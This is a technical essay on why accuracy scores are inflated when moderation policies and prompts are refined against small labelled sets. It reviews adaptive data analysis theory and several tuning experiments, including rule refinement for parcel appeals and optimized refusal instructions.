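In 2014, Hardt and Ullman, and separately Steinke and Ullman, proved that some such limit is unavoidable. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient algorithm with a sample of n items can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from a hostile analyst who knows the distribution the data came from. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) explains how the analyst uses about n² accurate answers to work out most of the sample, then asks about a property that none of the sampled items has but many others do. The answer computed from the sample is zero, which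 is badly wrong. The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving a separate answer for every candidate.

Methods that add noise to their answers reach the n² limit. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that randomness is essential in the worst case, because an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after roughly n questions. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, a deterministic method can do as well as a random one against an analyst with realistic computing power.

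These results rule out a perfect general remedy. But a safety team is not trying to reconstruct its own golden set, and n² is 40,000 for a set of 200 posts. The weakness of the positive guarantees will therefore limit a team with a few hundred posts long before the hardness results do.

### Guarantees for a few hundred posts

The most useful guarantee for a small set comes from counting possible runs of feedback, a method that Dwork and colleagues present alongside differential privacy. Suppose a team submits 20 edits one after another and learns only whether to accept or reject each one. There are 2²⁰ possible runs of answers, or about a million, so the team could end up with at most about a million different policies. Treating all of them as fixed candidates gives a margin that holds 95% of the time:

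√((ln H + ln 20) / 2n)

Here H is the number of possible runs of feedback. The table shows how far the final policy's score could exceed its true accuracy:

| What the editor learns from the set | 200 posts | 5,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the policy is fixed in advance | 8.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 answers, stopping after three acceptances | 16 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 accept-or-reject answers | 21 points | 4.1 points |
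| 20 exact scores | 52 points | 13 points |

Telling the editor less helps at either size. The second row limits how often the less common answer can occur, which is another idea from Dwork and colleagues. If the team agrees in advance to stop after three acceptances, only 1,351 runs are possible.

With 200 posts, however, even 20 yes-or-no answers leave a margin of error of 21 points. The Ladder does no better at this size. Ignoring constants, its bound for 100 submissions is about 37 points, and Zheng's tighter version gives about 28.

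These margins allow for the worst possible editor, so they don't predict how much inflation a team will see. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, even when nobody has tuned anything. For a policy with 85% accuracy, the 8.7-point margin in the first row would be about 4 points if calculated from the usual standard error. A team that tests 20 edits on 200 posts may well have inflation of only 3 points, but the theory can't guarantee that. With 5,000 posts and yes-or-no answers, it can rule out anything much above 4 points.

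### When the editor reads the posts

Thresholdout, the Ladder and the margins in the table require the editor to learn about the protected posts only through the permitted answers. Once the editor reads those posts, the guarantees no longer apply, however much noise the software adds to the scores.

In the invented medicine policy, the rule about relatives of people who have moved into care came from a single post. Nobody would have written that rule if a different post had been in the set, so replacing one example would change the policy, which differential privacy is supposed to prevent. The counting argument fails too, because an editor who reads the text of a post could write far more possible policies than one who sees only a yes or no.

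An editor can also learn about individual posts from a language model's summary of the errors, even if the summary quotes none of them. In the procedure that OpenAI described in 2023, the policy experts label the golden set themselves, so they have read every post before tuning starts, and hiding the scores from them afterwards wouldn't restore the guarantee.

### Short rules have less room to overfit

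Another kind of guarantee holds even when the editor has read the whole held-out set, because it depends on the length of the rules the editor wrote. The number of short rules is limited, and most can't fit the quirks of a large sample, so a short rule that scores well on thousands of examples will probably work on new ones too.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, use this to measure overfitting. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and who knows everything discovered in the field before then but nothing since. If a message of b bits is enough for this expert to reproduce a model, the model's score on n test examples can be wrong by at most the order of √(b / n). Anything the expert already knew doesn't count toward b, because it can't have come from the test set.

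Arora and Zhang applied the method to well-known image classifiers tested on 50,000 pictures. They described one, ResNet-152, in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English words and what they assumed the expert knew. The model's error rate on the test pictures was 4.5%, and the method guaranteed a true error rate below 7.4% for the shortest description and below 9.5% for the longest. This is a strong result because many research groups had reused the same test set for years.

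The method also works for written policies. If a team finished its first draft before anyone saw the golden set, only the later edits count. The four rules added to the medicine policy come to 178 characters, or about 178 bits at Arora and Zhang's estimate of one bit per character of English. The earlier formula gives a margin of 3.6 points with 50,000 posts, 11 points with 5,000 and 56 points with 200. The actual inflation in that invented case was 3.3 points, so the margin for 200 posts is correct but too wide to be useful.

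Length is a crude measure, since an odd rule about one post can be as short as a sensible general one. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a language model to estimate how probable a prompt's wording is, and their guarantee is tighter for more probable prompts. They tested it on prompts for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. To simulate excessive prompt tuning, they built each prompt one word fragment at a time, trying every fragment in CLIP's vocabulary of about 50,000 and keeping the one that scored best.

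Even this search hardly overfitted when it had plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best prompts had an error rate of 2.3% on the training pictures and 2.8% on new ones, where theory guaranteed a rate of at most 6.3%. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, the prompts couldn't fit them, and training and test accuracy fell together.

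With only 20 pictures per class, or 200 in all, the error rate was 2.0% on the training pictures and 13.8% on new ones, so the training score was almost 12 points too high. The guarantee was 63.4%. A search through every word fragment for ten prompts has more freedom than a person revising a policy, so a safety team shouldn't expect inflation of exactly this size. But the experiment shows that short prompts can overfit badly on a set as small as a typical golden set.

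Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to improve the guarantee for small sets, using between 150 and 300 examples from a hate speech dataset. An automatic optimizer that optimized only for accuracy produced a long question about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm. Its error rate was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on the test examples, a gap of 5.4 points. When the optimizer was also set to favour probable wording, it produced "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on the test examples.

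The simpler prompt did worse during tuning but better on the test, although the two test results had overlapping uncertainty ranges. Its error rate was guaranteed to be below 47%, a bound that Madras and colleagues acknowledge is too loose to be useful. Without information about the task, the older method generally gives no meaningful guarantee with fewer than 1,000 examples.

### Editors who are not adversaries

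Real editors don't try to exploit every answer they receive, which Blum and Hardt suggest may explain why reused test sets often cause less trouble than the worst case allows. An analyst who uses a test set only to check whether a new version scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder by hand.

Zrnic and Hardt studied two kinds of analyst who make limited use of past answers. A *progressive* analyst gradually forgets old answers, and a *conservative* one gives later answers less and less weight. If the analyst forgets or discounts answers fast enough, and a suitable algorithm answers the questions, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, much as it does for candidates fixed in advance. Arora and Zhang object that nobody can test whether researchers have such short memories, and that the theory doesn't show how to avoid or detect overfitting.

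The progressive model is a poor fit for policy tuning because a policy keeps its rules even if an editor forgets why they are there. A rule written to fit one post in the second round will still raise the score in the twentieth unless someone removes it. The conservative model is more plausible for a team that makes large changes early and then only adjusts the wording, but it doesn't fit a team that reads a new batch of errors in every round and writes a rule for each.

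## Experiments with automatic instruction tuning

A safety team usually tunes a policy once and rarely has enough labels to check the result properly. When a language model writes the edits, researchers can repeat the tuning dozens of times and score each resulting policy on hundreds of held-out examples. They can then measure the inflation in reported accuracy directly instead of calculating it from assumptions about the editor.

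The problem is older than automatic tuning. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho argued that earlier studies had overestimated how well models learn a task from a handful of examples, because the researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose their prompts. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful, those prompts did slightly better on average than prompts picked at random, and much worse than prompts chosen with a large held-out set.

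### A tuning loop with 600 held-out examples

The most thorough recent experiment comes from Hu and Tang. They started each run with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question.", and let a model revise it for up to 20 rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. The model read the current instruction and four examples that it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions.
2. The loop scored the new versions on the selection set.
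3. If the best new version scored higher than the current instruction, it became the current instruction.

The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 examples and stayed the same in every round. The errors shown to the model came from a separate feedback set of 256 examples, so a larger selection set made the loop's scores more reliable without showing the model anything extra. True accuracy was measured on another 600 examples that the loop never used.

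The experiments used three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for. In Banking77, it sorts customers' messages into 77 categories of banking problem. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did all three tasks, and one with 7 billion did TREC. Each model rewrote its own instructions. Every combination of model, task and set size had eight runs with different random samples.

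Hu and Tang call this study pre-registered, meaning they fixed the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished.

The two sorting tasks resemble moderation because the model picks a label from a fixed list, but neither involves a written policy. The models are much weaker than those a safety team would use. With the one-sentence instruction, the smaller model labelled 10.5% of TREC questions correctly and the larger one 37.2%. Hu and Tang also wrote a 141-word instruction that defined all 50 labels. It raised the larger model's accuracy to 54.5%, but the smaller model's only to 11.3%. A model that gains so little from definitions is a poor substitute for a classifier that has to follow a policy, so the larger model's results are probably the better guide to moderation.

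### Inflation with small and large selection sets

The table shows how far the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

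A golden set of 100 or 200 posts falls between the last two columns. Hu and Tang had predicted that inflation would be lower with 256 examples than with 16, and it was in all four cases, although on Banking77 the difference was not quite statistically significant.

More than half of the overstatement arose in the first three rounds. With 16 examples, it averaged 7.6 points in those rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. Hu and Tang suggest that it levels off because of "lock-in": once the loop has kept a version with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same examples, and few do. Lock-in would limit the inflation, but it could also make the loop keep a version that it chose partly by luck. The evidence is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it, because rewrites that really improve the instruction also become rarer as tuning goes on.

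The first round is a fair test of the winner's curse formula because the loop has not yet reused any scores. Hu and Tang applied their version of the formula to data from separate pilot runs. It implied that the scores of rewrites kept in the first round would be 9.0 points too high with 16 examples and 3.8 points too high with 64. The observed figures were 9.1 and 3.2. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and the formula was sometimes wrong by several points for individual tasks.

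In another set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out examples, including those the loop rejected, and found that most made the instruction worse. On TREC, at least three-quarters of the first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and in the worst case the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 13.5 points. Having a stronger model do the rewriting made little difference.

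The loop rejected most of the harmful rewrites, but not all. With 16 selection examples, the runs in the main study kept 69 rewrites. Of these, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, 13 of them by at least 1.8 points. With 256 examples, the runs kept 150 rewrites, of which 49 lowered accuracy, but only 17 by at least 1.8 points. The larger selection set filtered out most of the very bad rewrites, but the loop still kept some bad ones.

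### Real gains and failed predictions

Tuning can work well even when it badly inflates the reported accuracy. On TREC, the larger model's held-out accuracy rose by 14.0 points with 16 selection examples and by 20.4 with 256. The smaller model's rose by 13.7 and 24.2 points, respectively. These results match Hu and Tang's prediction that a larger selection set would produce larger real gains.

The same prediction failed on GSM8K, where tuning raised accuracy by 1.5 points with 16 examples and 3.1 with 256, a difference well within the noise. On Banking77, accuracy had fallen by an average of 5.4 points in three early runs with 16 examples, and Hu and Tang predicted another loss. In the eight new runs it fell by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points in those runs, so nearly all the progress the loop recorded was illusory. The last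 two hypotheses were that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite would give better final instructions, and the results supported neither.

A safety team usually starts from a draft that already works, which leaves less room for improvement than a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang therefore ran a follow-up in which a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started with an instruction from one of its earlier runs. That instruction had a held-out accuracy of 63.5% on TREC and 65.0% on Banking77.

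| Task and selection set | Gain on selection set | Gain on held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 16 examples | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC, 256 examples | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Banking77, 16 examples | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Banking77, 256 examples | 3.6 | 2.0 |

None of the gain was real with 16 examples, but with 256, about three-quarters of it was real on TREC and just over half on Banking77. These averages are exploratory because they combine four planned runs with four that Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results. However, of all the study's experiments, this one is closest to what a team does when it refines a decent policy.

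### The scores that GEPA and MIPROv2 report

Hu and Tang also tested two optimizers that developers already use. One of them, GEPA, keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It picks one that does best on at least some of the selection examples, runs it on a few training examples, and has a language model read the transcripts and write a revision. If the revision does better than the original on those examples, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest selection score.

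MIPROv2 first has a language model write a batch of instructions. It then searches among them by Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to choose the next instruction to try.

Both optimizers tuned prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, with a larger Qwen model writing the candidates. The table shows average gains over five runs:

| Optimizer and task | Selection gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Selection gain, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
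|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a tuned prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a tuned prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so these figures do not cast doubt on them. The figures do mean that a user who tunes a prompt with 16 examples and relies on the improvement shown in GEPA's own output could be wrong by 20 points or more.

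The GEPA rows also show that a small selection set need not produce a worse prompt. In the runs that started from one sentence, GEPA built up a pool of 91 candidates when it used 16 examples and only 9 when it used 256, for the same total number of scored examples. The wider search made up for the noisier scores, and the held-out gains were about the same. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions in both cases, so the larger set could help only by improving its choice. On TREC, the larger set led to a better choice in all five runs and roughly doubled the real gain.

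GEPA's results also give a rough measure of how much adaptive reuse adds to the overstatement. Given the size of GEPA's pool, the winner's curse formula, which does not account for reuse, predicts an overstatement of 12 to 15 points in the four cases with 16 examples. The actual overstatement was 19 to 27 points, or 1.5 to 1.9 times the prediction. The excess is substantial but far smaller than the worst-case theory allows.

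### Comparing a gain with pure luck

Giummarra and colleagues simulated how large a gain luck alone would have produced for GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt leaves the prompt unchanged and edits a separate page of advice, keeping an edit only if the selection score rises. For each selection example, the researchers took the difference between the final version's score and the starting version's score. They shifted these differences so that they averaged zero, then flipped their signs at random. They repeated this for as many candidates as the optimizer had tried and kept the best result, which gave the gain from one search in which nothing really improved. They simulated 20,000 such searches for each run.

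DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that produced the earlier maths results, also answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. GEPA gained 1.3 points on the selection set, less than the 2.6 points typical of luck, and lost 0.8 points on 500 held-out questions. SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20. That edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points, while luck would typically have raised it by 5.9. The final page of advice lowered the held-out score by 6.2 points.

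The edit added an instruction to keep qualifying phrases in answers, for example "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". A few of the selection questions had reference answers with such phrases, but most questions did not, and the scoring penalised the extra words. A moderation rule written for a few unusual posts can fail in the same way.

Giummarra and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA selection score by 15.6 points, from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. They ran no luck simulation for this model. The plain one-line prompt had scored 82.2% on the held-out questions, about 20 points more than SkillOpt's starting score on the selection questions. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. SkillOpt may have fixed a problem that existed only in its own selection runs. A luck simulation couldn't have detected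 this, because it assumes that the selection and held-out scores measure the same thing.

GEPA's gains on maths problems did carry over to 250 held-out problems, where the share of correct answers rose by 5.6 percentage points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen. The researchers then read every DeepSeek answer whose mark had changed. With GEPA's prompt, 18 answers went from being marked wrong to being marked right. In 12 of those cases, the model had previously run out of space before giving a final answer. In the other six, its earlier answer had been equivalent to the correct one but in a form that the marking program did not accept. The researchers found no case of the new prompt correcting a demonstrable mistake in the mathematics.

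The improvement was valid under the benchmark's rules and carried over to new problems, but it did not come from better mathematics. A policy tuned on a golden set could similarly teach the model the labellers' conventions, such as always choosing the more serious category when two apply. That raises held-out accuracy if the same people labelled the tuning and held-out sets, whether or not the conventions are good.

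Each figure comes from a single run. When the researchers ran the whole Qwen procedure twice, SkillOpt's page of advice lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.3 points the first time and 3.2 the second.

### Gains on a legal rule, and the errors behind them

None of these tasks involves applying a written rule to a case, which is central to moderation. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) included one that does, in which a model decides whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under US federal rules. The paper's other tasks were exam questions, competition maths, following formatting instructions and removing private details from requests. GPT-5 revised the prompts over at most three rounds, and two smaller OpenAI models used them.

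In 17 runs, GPT-5's revisions raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set, which was used to select prompts, and by 5.2 points on the test set. About two-thirds of the validation gain therefore also appeared on the test set. By a rough calculation, the 2.7-point difference is barely larger than its standard error, because most validation sets had only about 25 examples. However, in eight runs the tool returned its last prompt instead of the best-scoring one, which probably reduced the inflation.

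The hearsay results were worse than average. GPT-5 replaced a one-line task description with a six-step procedure that included a warning about statements that contain other claims. For one model, accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on the validation set, but only from 35 to 36 correct answers out of 49 on the test set. For the other model, it rose from 68% to 80% on the validation set and fell from 35 to 34 correct answers on the test set. With so few examples, the overstatement in a single hearsay run has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so these results are illustrations rather than precise measurements.

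The test totals also don't show how many of the models' answers changed. The new prompt corrected seven of the first model's answers and made six correct ones wrong; for the second model, the figures were eight and nine. Mitra and Mahmud call the total number of changes *churn*, and in five of their nine combinations of task and model it was at least five times the net change. Random variation between runs explains little of this, at least on the formatting task, where re-running an unchanged prompt altered only one result out of 42. On a platform, a policy edit that doesn't change accuracy could still reverse the decision on a large share of difficult posts.

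Reported accuracy is also more inflated when the candidate prompts disagree on more examples. The two hearsay prompts changed the verdict on 27% and 35% of the test examples, whereas the earlier table of selection bias assumed 10% disagreement. At 30% disagreement, the highest-scoring of three equally good prompts would score about 6.5 points too high on 25 examples.

### What the editor is allowed to see

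Mitra and Mahmud tested what happens when an optimizer sees the test examples. An earlier version of their tool tuned a hearsay prompt that started at 68.8% accuracy on 64 test examples. Accuracy on those examples rose to 73.4% when the tool hid them from GPT-5, and to 95.3% when it gave them to GPT-5 as feedback. The apparent gain was more than five times as large with the same model and task. A safety team that reads the errors in its golden set and then reports its score on that set is likewise measuring accuracy on examples it has already seen. The experiment was a single pair of runs, and a small set of similar legal puzzles may be unusually easy to fit.

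Hu and Tang's data suggest a much smaller effect. The model saw errors from the selection set in their early runs, but from a separate set in the main study.

| Selection examples | Overstatement, errors from selection set | Overstatement, errors from separate set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

These are averages over the last ten rounds. The differences are within the margin of error, and the two groups of runs covered slightly different models and tasks. But if reading the selection errors had added as much as it did in the hearsay test, the effect should have been visible here.

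Differences in how much freedom the editors had probably account for some of the contrast. Hu and Tang's models were given four errors at a time and had to keep the instruction under 120 words. They were also small, and were prompted to make changes that would help "on this task in general". GPT-5 is far more capable, and in Mitra and Mahmud's main runs it was given every error in the feedback set at once, with no such word limit.

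A tuned prompt can overfit without copying examples. In the main runs, Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 to prefer abstract rules and not to reuse the scenario of any example it had seen, even with different names. They then searched the 19 final prompts for any run of eight words that also appeared in the data. Sixteen had none, and the matches in the other three were only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template. The validation gains still shrank on the test set. In ten further hearsay runs that all started from the same first revision, validation accuracy rose, but test accuracy ended on average more than 5 points lower than with the original prompt.

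Another way to limit overfitting is to withhold information from the optimizer. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe ReASearch, an optimizer in which a model reads full transcripts from the training examples but sees only overall accuracy on the validation set. They report that this avoids overfitting to the validation set. At the end, the model reviews the whole search history and may choose a prompt other than the one with the highest validation score, or write a new one. In some runs, its choice did better on the test set than the prompt with the highest validation score. ReASearch's prompts improved test accuracy by 2 to 18 points, depending on the task.

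All the editors in these experiments were language models. A policy expert may recognise that an error comes from an odd post and leave the policy alone, which would reduce overfitting. But an expert who labelled the golden set may remember its posts and write exceptions for them. These experiments can't show which tendency matters more.

### Instructions that grow one rule at a time

Tuned instructions tend to get longer. In Hu and Tang's runs, GEPA turned one sentence into 755 words on TREC and 2,151 words on Banking77, several times the length OpenAI recommends for a policy. On Banking77, the long prompt had a held-out accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 65.0% for an instruction of fewer than 90 words that the simpler loop produced with the same model. On TREC, the longer prompt did better, with 69.5% against 63.5%. Each figure describes only one prompt, but the Banking77 results show that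 2,000 extra words can fail to improve accuracy.

Some of the added text fits individual training examples. The advice SkillOpt wrote for DeepSeek's maths problems included general strategies, such as dealing with the inner variable first in a nested problem, but also a formula for distances in a regular octahedron and a special case for a right-angled triangle with sides of 8, 15 and 17. Giummarra and colleagues traced the formula and the special case to particular training problems. Both are true and harmless, but they will almost never apply to a new problem, like a moderation exception for threats about food.

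Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, attribute this kind of growth to methods that examine one example at a time and add a small edit after each. These methods don't identify which errors are common, so they can add as much text for a rare mistake as for a frequent one. In SAGE, their alternative, one AI agent analyses all the errors together and proposes explanations. Other agents count how many errors each explanation covers, and a final group rewrites the whole prompt to address the most important problems.

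Their benchmark results only modestly support this argument. The tasks were translating descriptions of financial formulas into code, labelling items in financial text, and operating simulated apps. The table shows test accuracy. ACE adds edits after single examples, while in the simple search a model generates random rewrites based on a summary of the errors.

| Method | Financial formulas | Financial text | Simulated apps |
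|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| ACE | 85.0% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Simple search | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

All three methods produced large gains on examples they had not used, and the differences between them are small given test sets of 168 to 441 examples. On the financial text task, SAGE reached the highest training accuracy, but the simple search had the highest test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can push training accuracy well above test accuracy. SAGE's more careful error analysis therefore did not prevent it from overfitting the examples it had analysed.

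### Selection bias with fresh data in every round

Zhu and colleagues also used SAGE on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, for eight cycles. In each cycle, SAGE analysed recent conversations and proposed up to three new prompts, which Slingshot tested against the current prompt on live users for about 48 hours. The company then adopted the prompt that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, provided that the prompt passed safety checks. Clinical experts reviewed every proposed prompt but did not edit any.

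Seven of the eight cycles produced a winner. Multiplying the winners' measured gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4%. Each cycle compared the prompts on new data, so no prompt had been fitted to the conversations it was tested on, but the winner's curse still inflated the total.

Zhu and colleagues corrected for this statistically, pulling each winner's gain towards the average of all the prompts tested, which reduced the total to 13.2%. Nobody can check that figure directly, because no group of users stayed on the original prompt throughout. The share of all Ash users returning the next day, averaged over a week, rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, and they do not treat this rise as confirmation.

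## Studies of refined rules in moderation and compliance

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of people refining written rules against labelled cases. It describes how a large Chinese delivery company automated its decisions on appeals about damaged parcels. An auditor approves or rejects each appeal and assigns it a category, and the company wanted written rules that would let software do the same.

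### Refining 62 rules for parcel appeals

A language model wrote the first draft from records of two auditors' work. Experts then refined it over eight rounds, which took about 70 hours of their time. Each round had four steps:

1. A model applied the rules to 10 to 20 labelled cases.
2. The experts sorted its errors into cases that no rule covered, cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and cases where rules conflicted. They grouped errors with the same underlying cause.
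3. They wrote one fix for each group.
4. They checked that the fixes had not broken cases the rules already got right.

A check on old cases can miss a bad rule. In round three, the experts added a rule to reject appeals that carried a certain liability code. The rule fitted the cases that prompted it, but accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on new cases in round five. The drop occurred because the company's system shows the current code, which a reviewer may have only just assigned.

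This process is very close to what a safety team does, and the paper gives all four scores needed to calculate overstatement. The table shows how much the eight rounds improved approve-or-reject accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model applying the rules | Gain on 111 tuning cases | Gain on held-out cases | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | 9.7 | −1.3 (40 cases) | 11.0 |
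| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.7 | 3.1 (139 cases) | 11.6 |

With the final rules, the five models averaged 78.9% on the tuning cases and 75.1% on the 40 held-out cases. This 3.8-point gap hides most of the overfitting because the held-out cases were easier. The first draft of the rules had scored 69.2% on the tuning cases and 76.4% on the held-out ones.

The two rows are not independent, since Opus is one of the five models and the 139 cases include the 40. If the first and final rules differed in whether they got a case right on about 20% of cases, as similar versions did, the standard error of the overstatement for Opus is roughly 6 points. The researchers retrieved the held-out cases in a new format, which lowered Opus's score by 4.6 points when they tried it on the tuning cases, so some of the overstatement may come from the format.

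The rules helped much more with categories. Category accuracy rose by 15.6 points on the tuning cases and 15.8 on the 40 held-out cases, so the full gain carried over to cases not used for tuning. The categories are the company's own conventions, which a model is unlikely to infer without the rules.

Two of the three fixes that Zha and colleagues highlight for parcel appeals use the wording of reviewers' comments to infer the decision, but a moderation classifier has no such comments in its input.

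### The rules as a computer program

The company also turned the rules into a program of 1,193 lines, which a curator edited daily for 22 days. The program approves an appeal unless a rule says otherwise. About three-quarters of appeals deserve approval, so a program that approved everything would already look fairly accurate:

| Cases | Compiled rules | Approving everything | Difference (points) |
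|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning benchmark (993) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 5.0 |
| Held-out set (1,462) | 77.3% | 76.6% | 0.7 |
| Later data (894) | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
| Separate held-out set (139) | 74.1% | 77.0% | −2.9 |

On the 1,462 held-out cases, the program got about ten more right than approving everything would have, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It caught 29% of the appeals that deserved rejection, down from 39% on the tuning benchmark.

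Even these figures may be too favourable. Zha and colleagues treat the 1,462 cases as held out because the team collected them just before the 22 days of editing. But the team had the cases throughout the editing and switched between labelled sets as it scored new versions, so the collection date doesn't show that the cases were held out. The auditors also saw the system's recommendation before recording their own decisions, which may have biased their labels towards it. The paper's figure of 3,349 cases for the deployment is the total of the first three rows, so it includes the tuning benchmark.

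The researchers acknowledge that the later data are not a clean test either, because the curator wrote several rules after studying patterns in those 894 cases. Between an earlier version and the final one, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on the later data but only 0.3 points on the 1,462 held-out cases.

On the 139 cases, the program did worse than Opus with no rules, which scored 82.7%. Opus with the refined rules scored 77.2%, but it caught 90% of the appeals that deserved rejection, compared with 56% without rules. A company that cares most about catching these appeals might prefer Opus with the refined rules, despite its lower accuracy.

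Zha and colleagues say the program did poorly because the mix of cases differed from the one it was built for. That can't fully explain the comparison with Opus, which was only 43.8% accurate without rules on the tuning benchmark. The share of appeals that deserve rejection is nearly the same in both sets, so Opus probably received different information or instructions in the two tests.

Changing test sets also produced a false trend. The team's records seemed to show accuracy falling from 81.1% to 77.3% as the program developed, because the first figure came from the tuning benchmark and the second from the held-out set. On the tuning benchmark alone, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points from its peak, and on the held-out set it rose slightly towards the end. The same mistake can create false progress, since approving everything scores 2 points higher on the held-out set than on the tuning benchmark.

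### An automated regression check

Zha and colleagues also used language models to refine the rules, at a cost of $5 to $10 for eight rounds. Each round used a batch of 15 cases. After every round, the software reran the previous batch and undid the new edits if accuracy had fallen by more than 2 points. Since one case in 15 is worth 6.7 points, a net loss of one case was enough to undo the edits.

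This regression check did not measurably change approve-or-reject accuracy on the 139 cases, and it lowered category accuracy by about 5 points, so the researchers turned it off. They still argue that such checks are essential, because a colleague's four-rule redesign, adopted without one, scored 66.8% on the tuning cases. Almost any labelled set would reveal a change that harmful, but fifteen cases are too few to detect a slightly harmful one.

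In all three runs with the check on, the best version got 14 of the 15 cases in its batch right (93.3%). With the resulting rules, Opus averaged 80.3% on the 139 cases, 13 points lower. The winner's curse formula gives an expected inflation of about 15 points for the best of eight independent scores on 15 cases, so luck could account for the whole gap.

The true gap may be larger, because 99 of the 139 cases that Zha and colleagues describe as clean come from the same training records as the tuning batches. They report excluding only the other 40 from the tuning pool.

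### Held-out errors in a refinement round

To see whether the method worked elsewhere, the researchers hand-refined rules for deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay. They used 30 cases for refinement and described another 64 as held out. Average accuracy on the 64 cases across three models rose from 83.9% with the first draft to 84.9% after one round of refinement and 92.2% after two.

However, an appendix explains that the round-one edits drew on Opus's errors on the 64 cases as well as errors on the 30. Those edits also made the models much worse at one type of case, with accuracy falling to between 29% and 57%. Round two fixed this problem, which had been measured on the same 64 cases. The 92.2% is therefore accuracy on cases that were used to tune the rules.

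The automated version instead lowered average accuracy on hearsay, from 74.9% to 72.7% on 61 cases. The two results are only loosely comparable because the editor and most of the models were different.

### Optimized safety instructions

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimized the instruction that tells a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, rather than a classifier. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and 300 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, split equally into training, selection and test sets.

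In one search, an algorithm repeatedly changed words in a short addition to the instruction while keeping the text roughly readable. The researchers scored 747 versions on the selection set and kept the 65 that beat the original instruction on both attack success (how often the chatbot complied with harmful requests) and over-refusal (how often it refused harmless ones). On the test set, 31 of those 65 beat the original on both measures again.

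The failure of the other 34 does not show that they were overfitted. The selection rule required no minimum improvement, so a version could qualify by a fraction of a point and fail just as narrowly. One version that failed had cut attack success by 1.69 points on the test set but raised over-refusal by 0.04 points. A version with no real effect would have a roughly even chance on each measure, so it would pass the test about a quarter of the time. Of the 65 versions, 48% passed, which suggests a mixture of small real improvements and luck.

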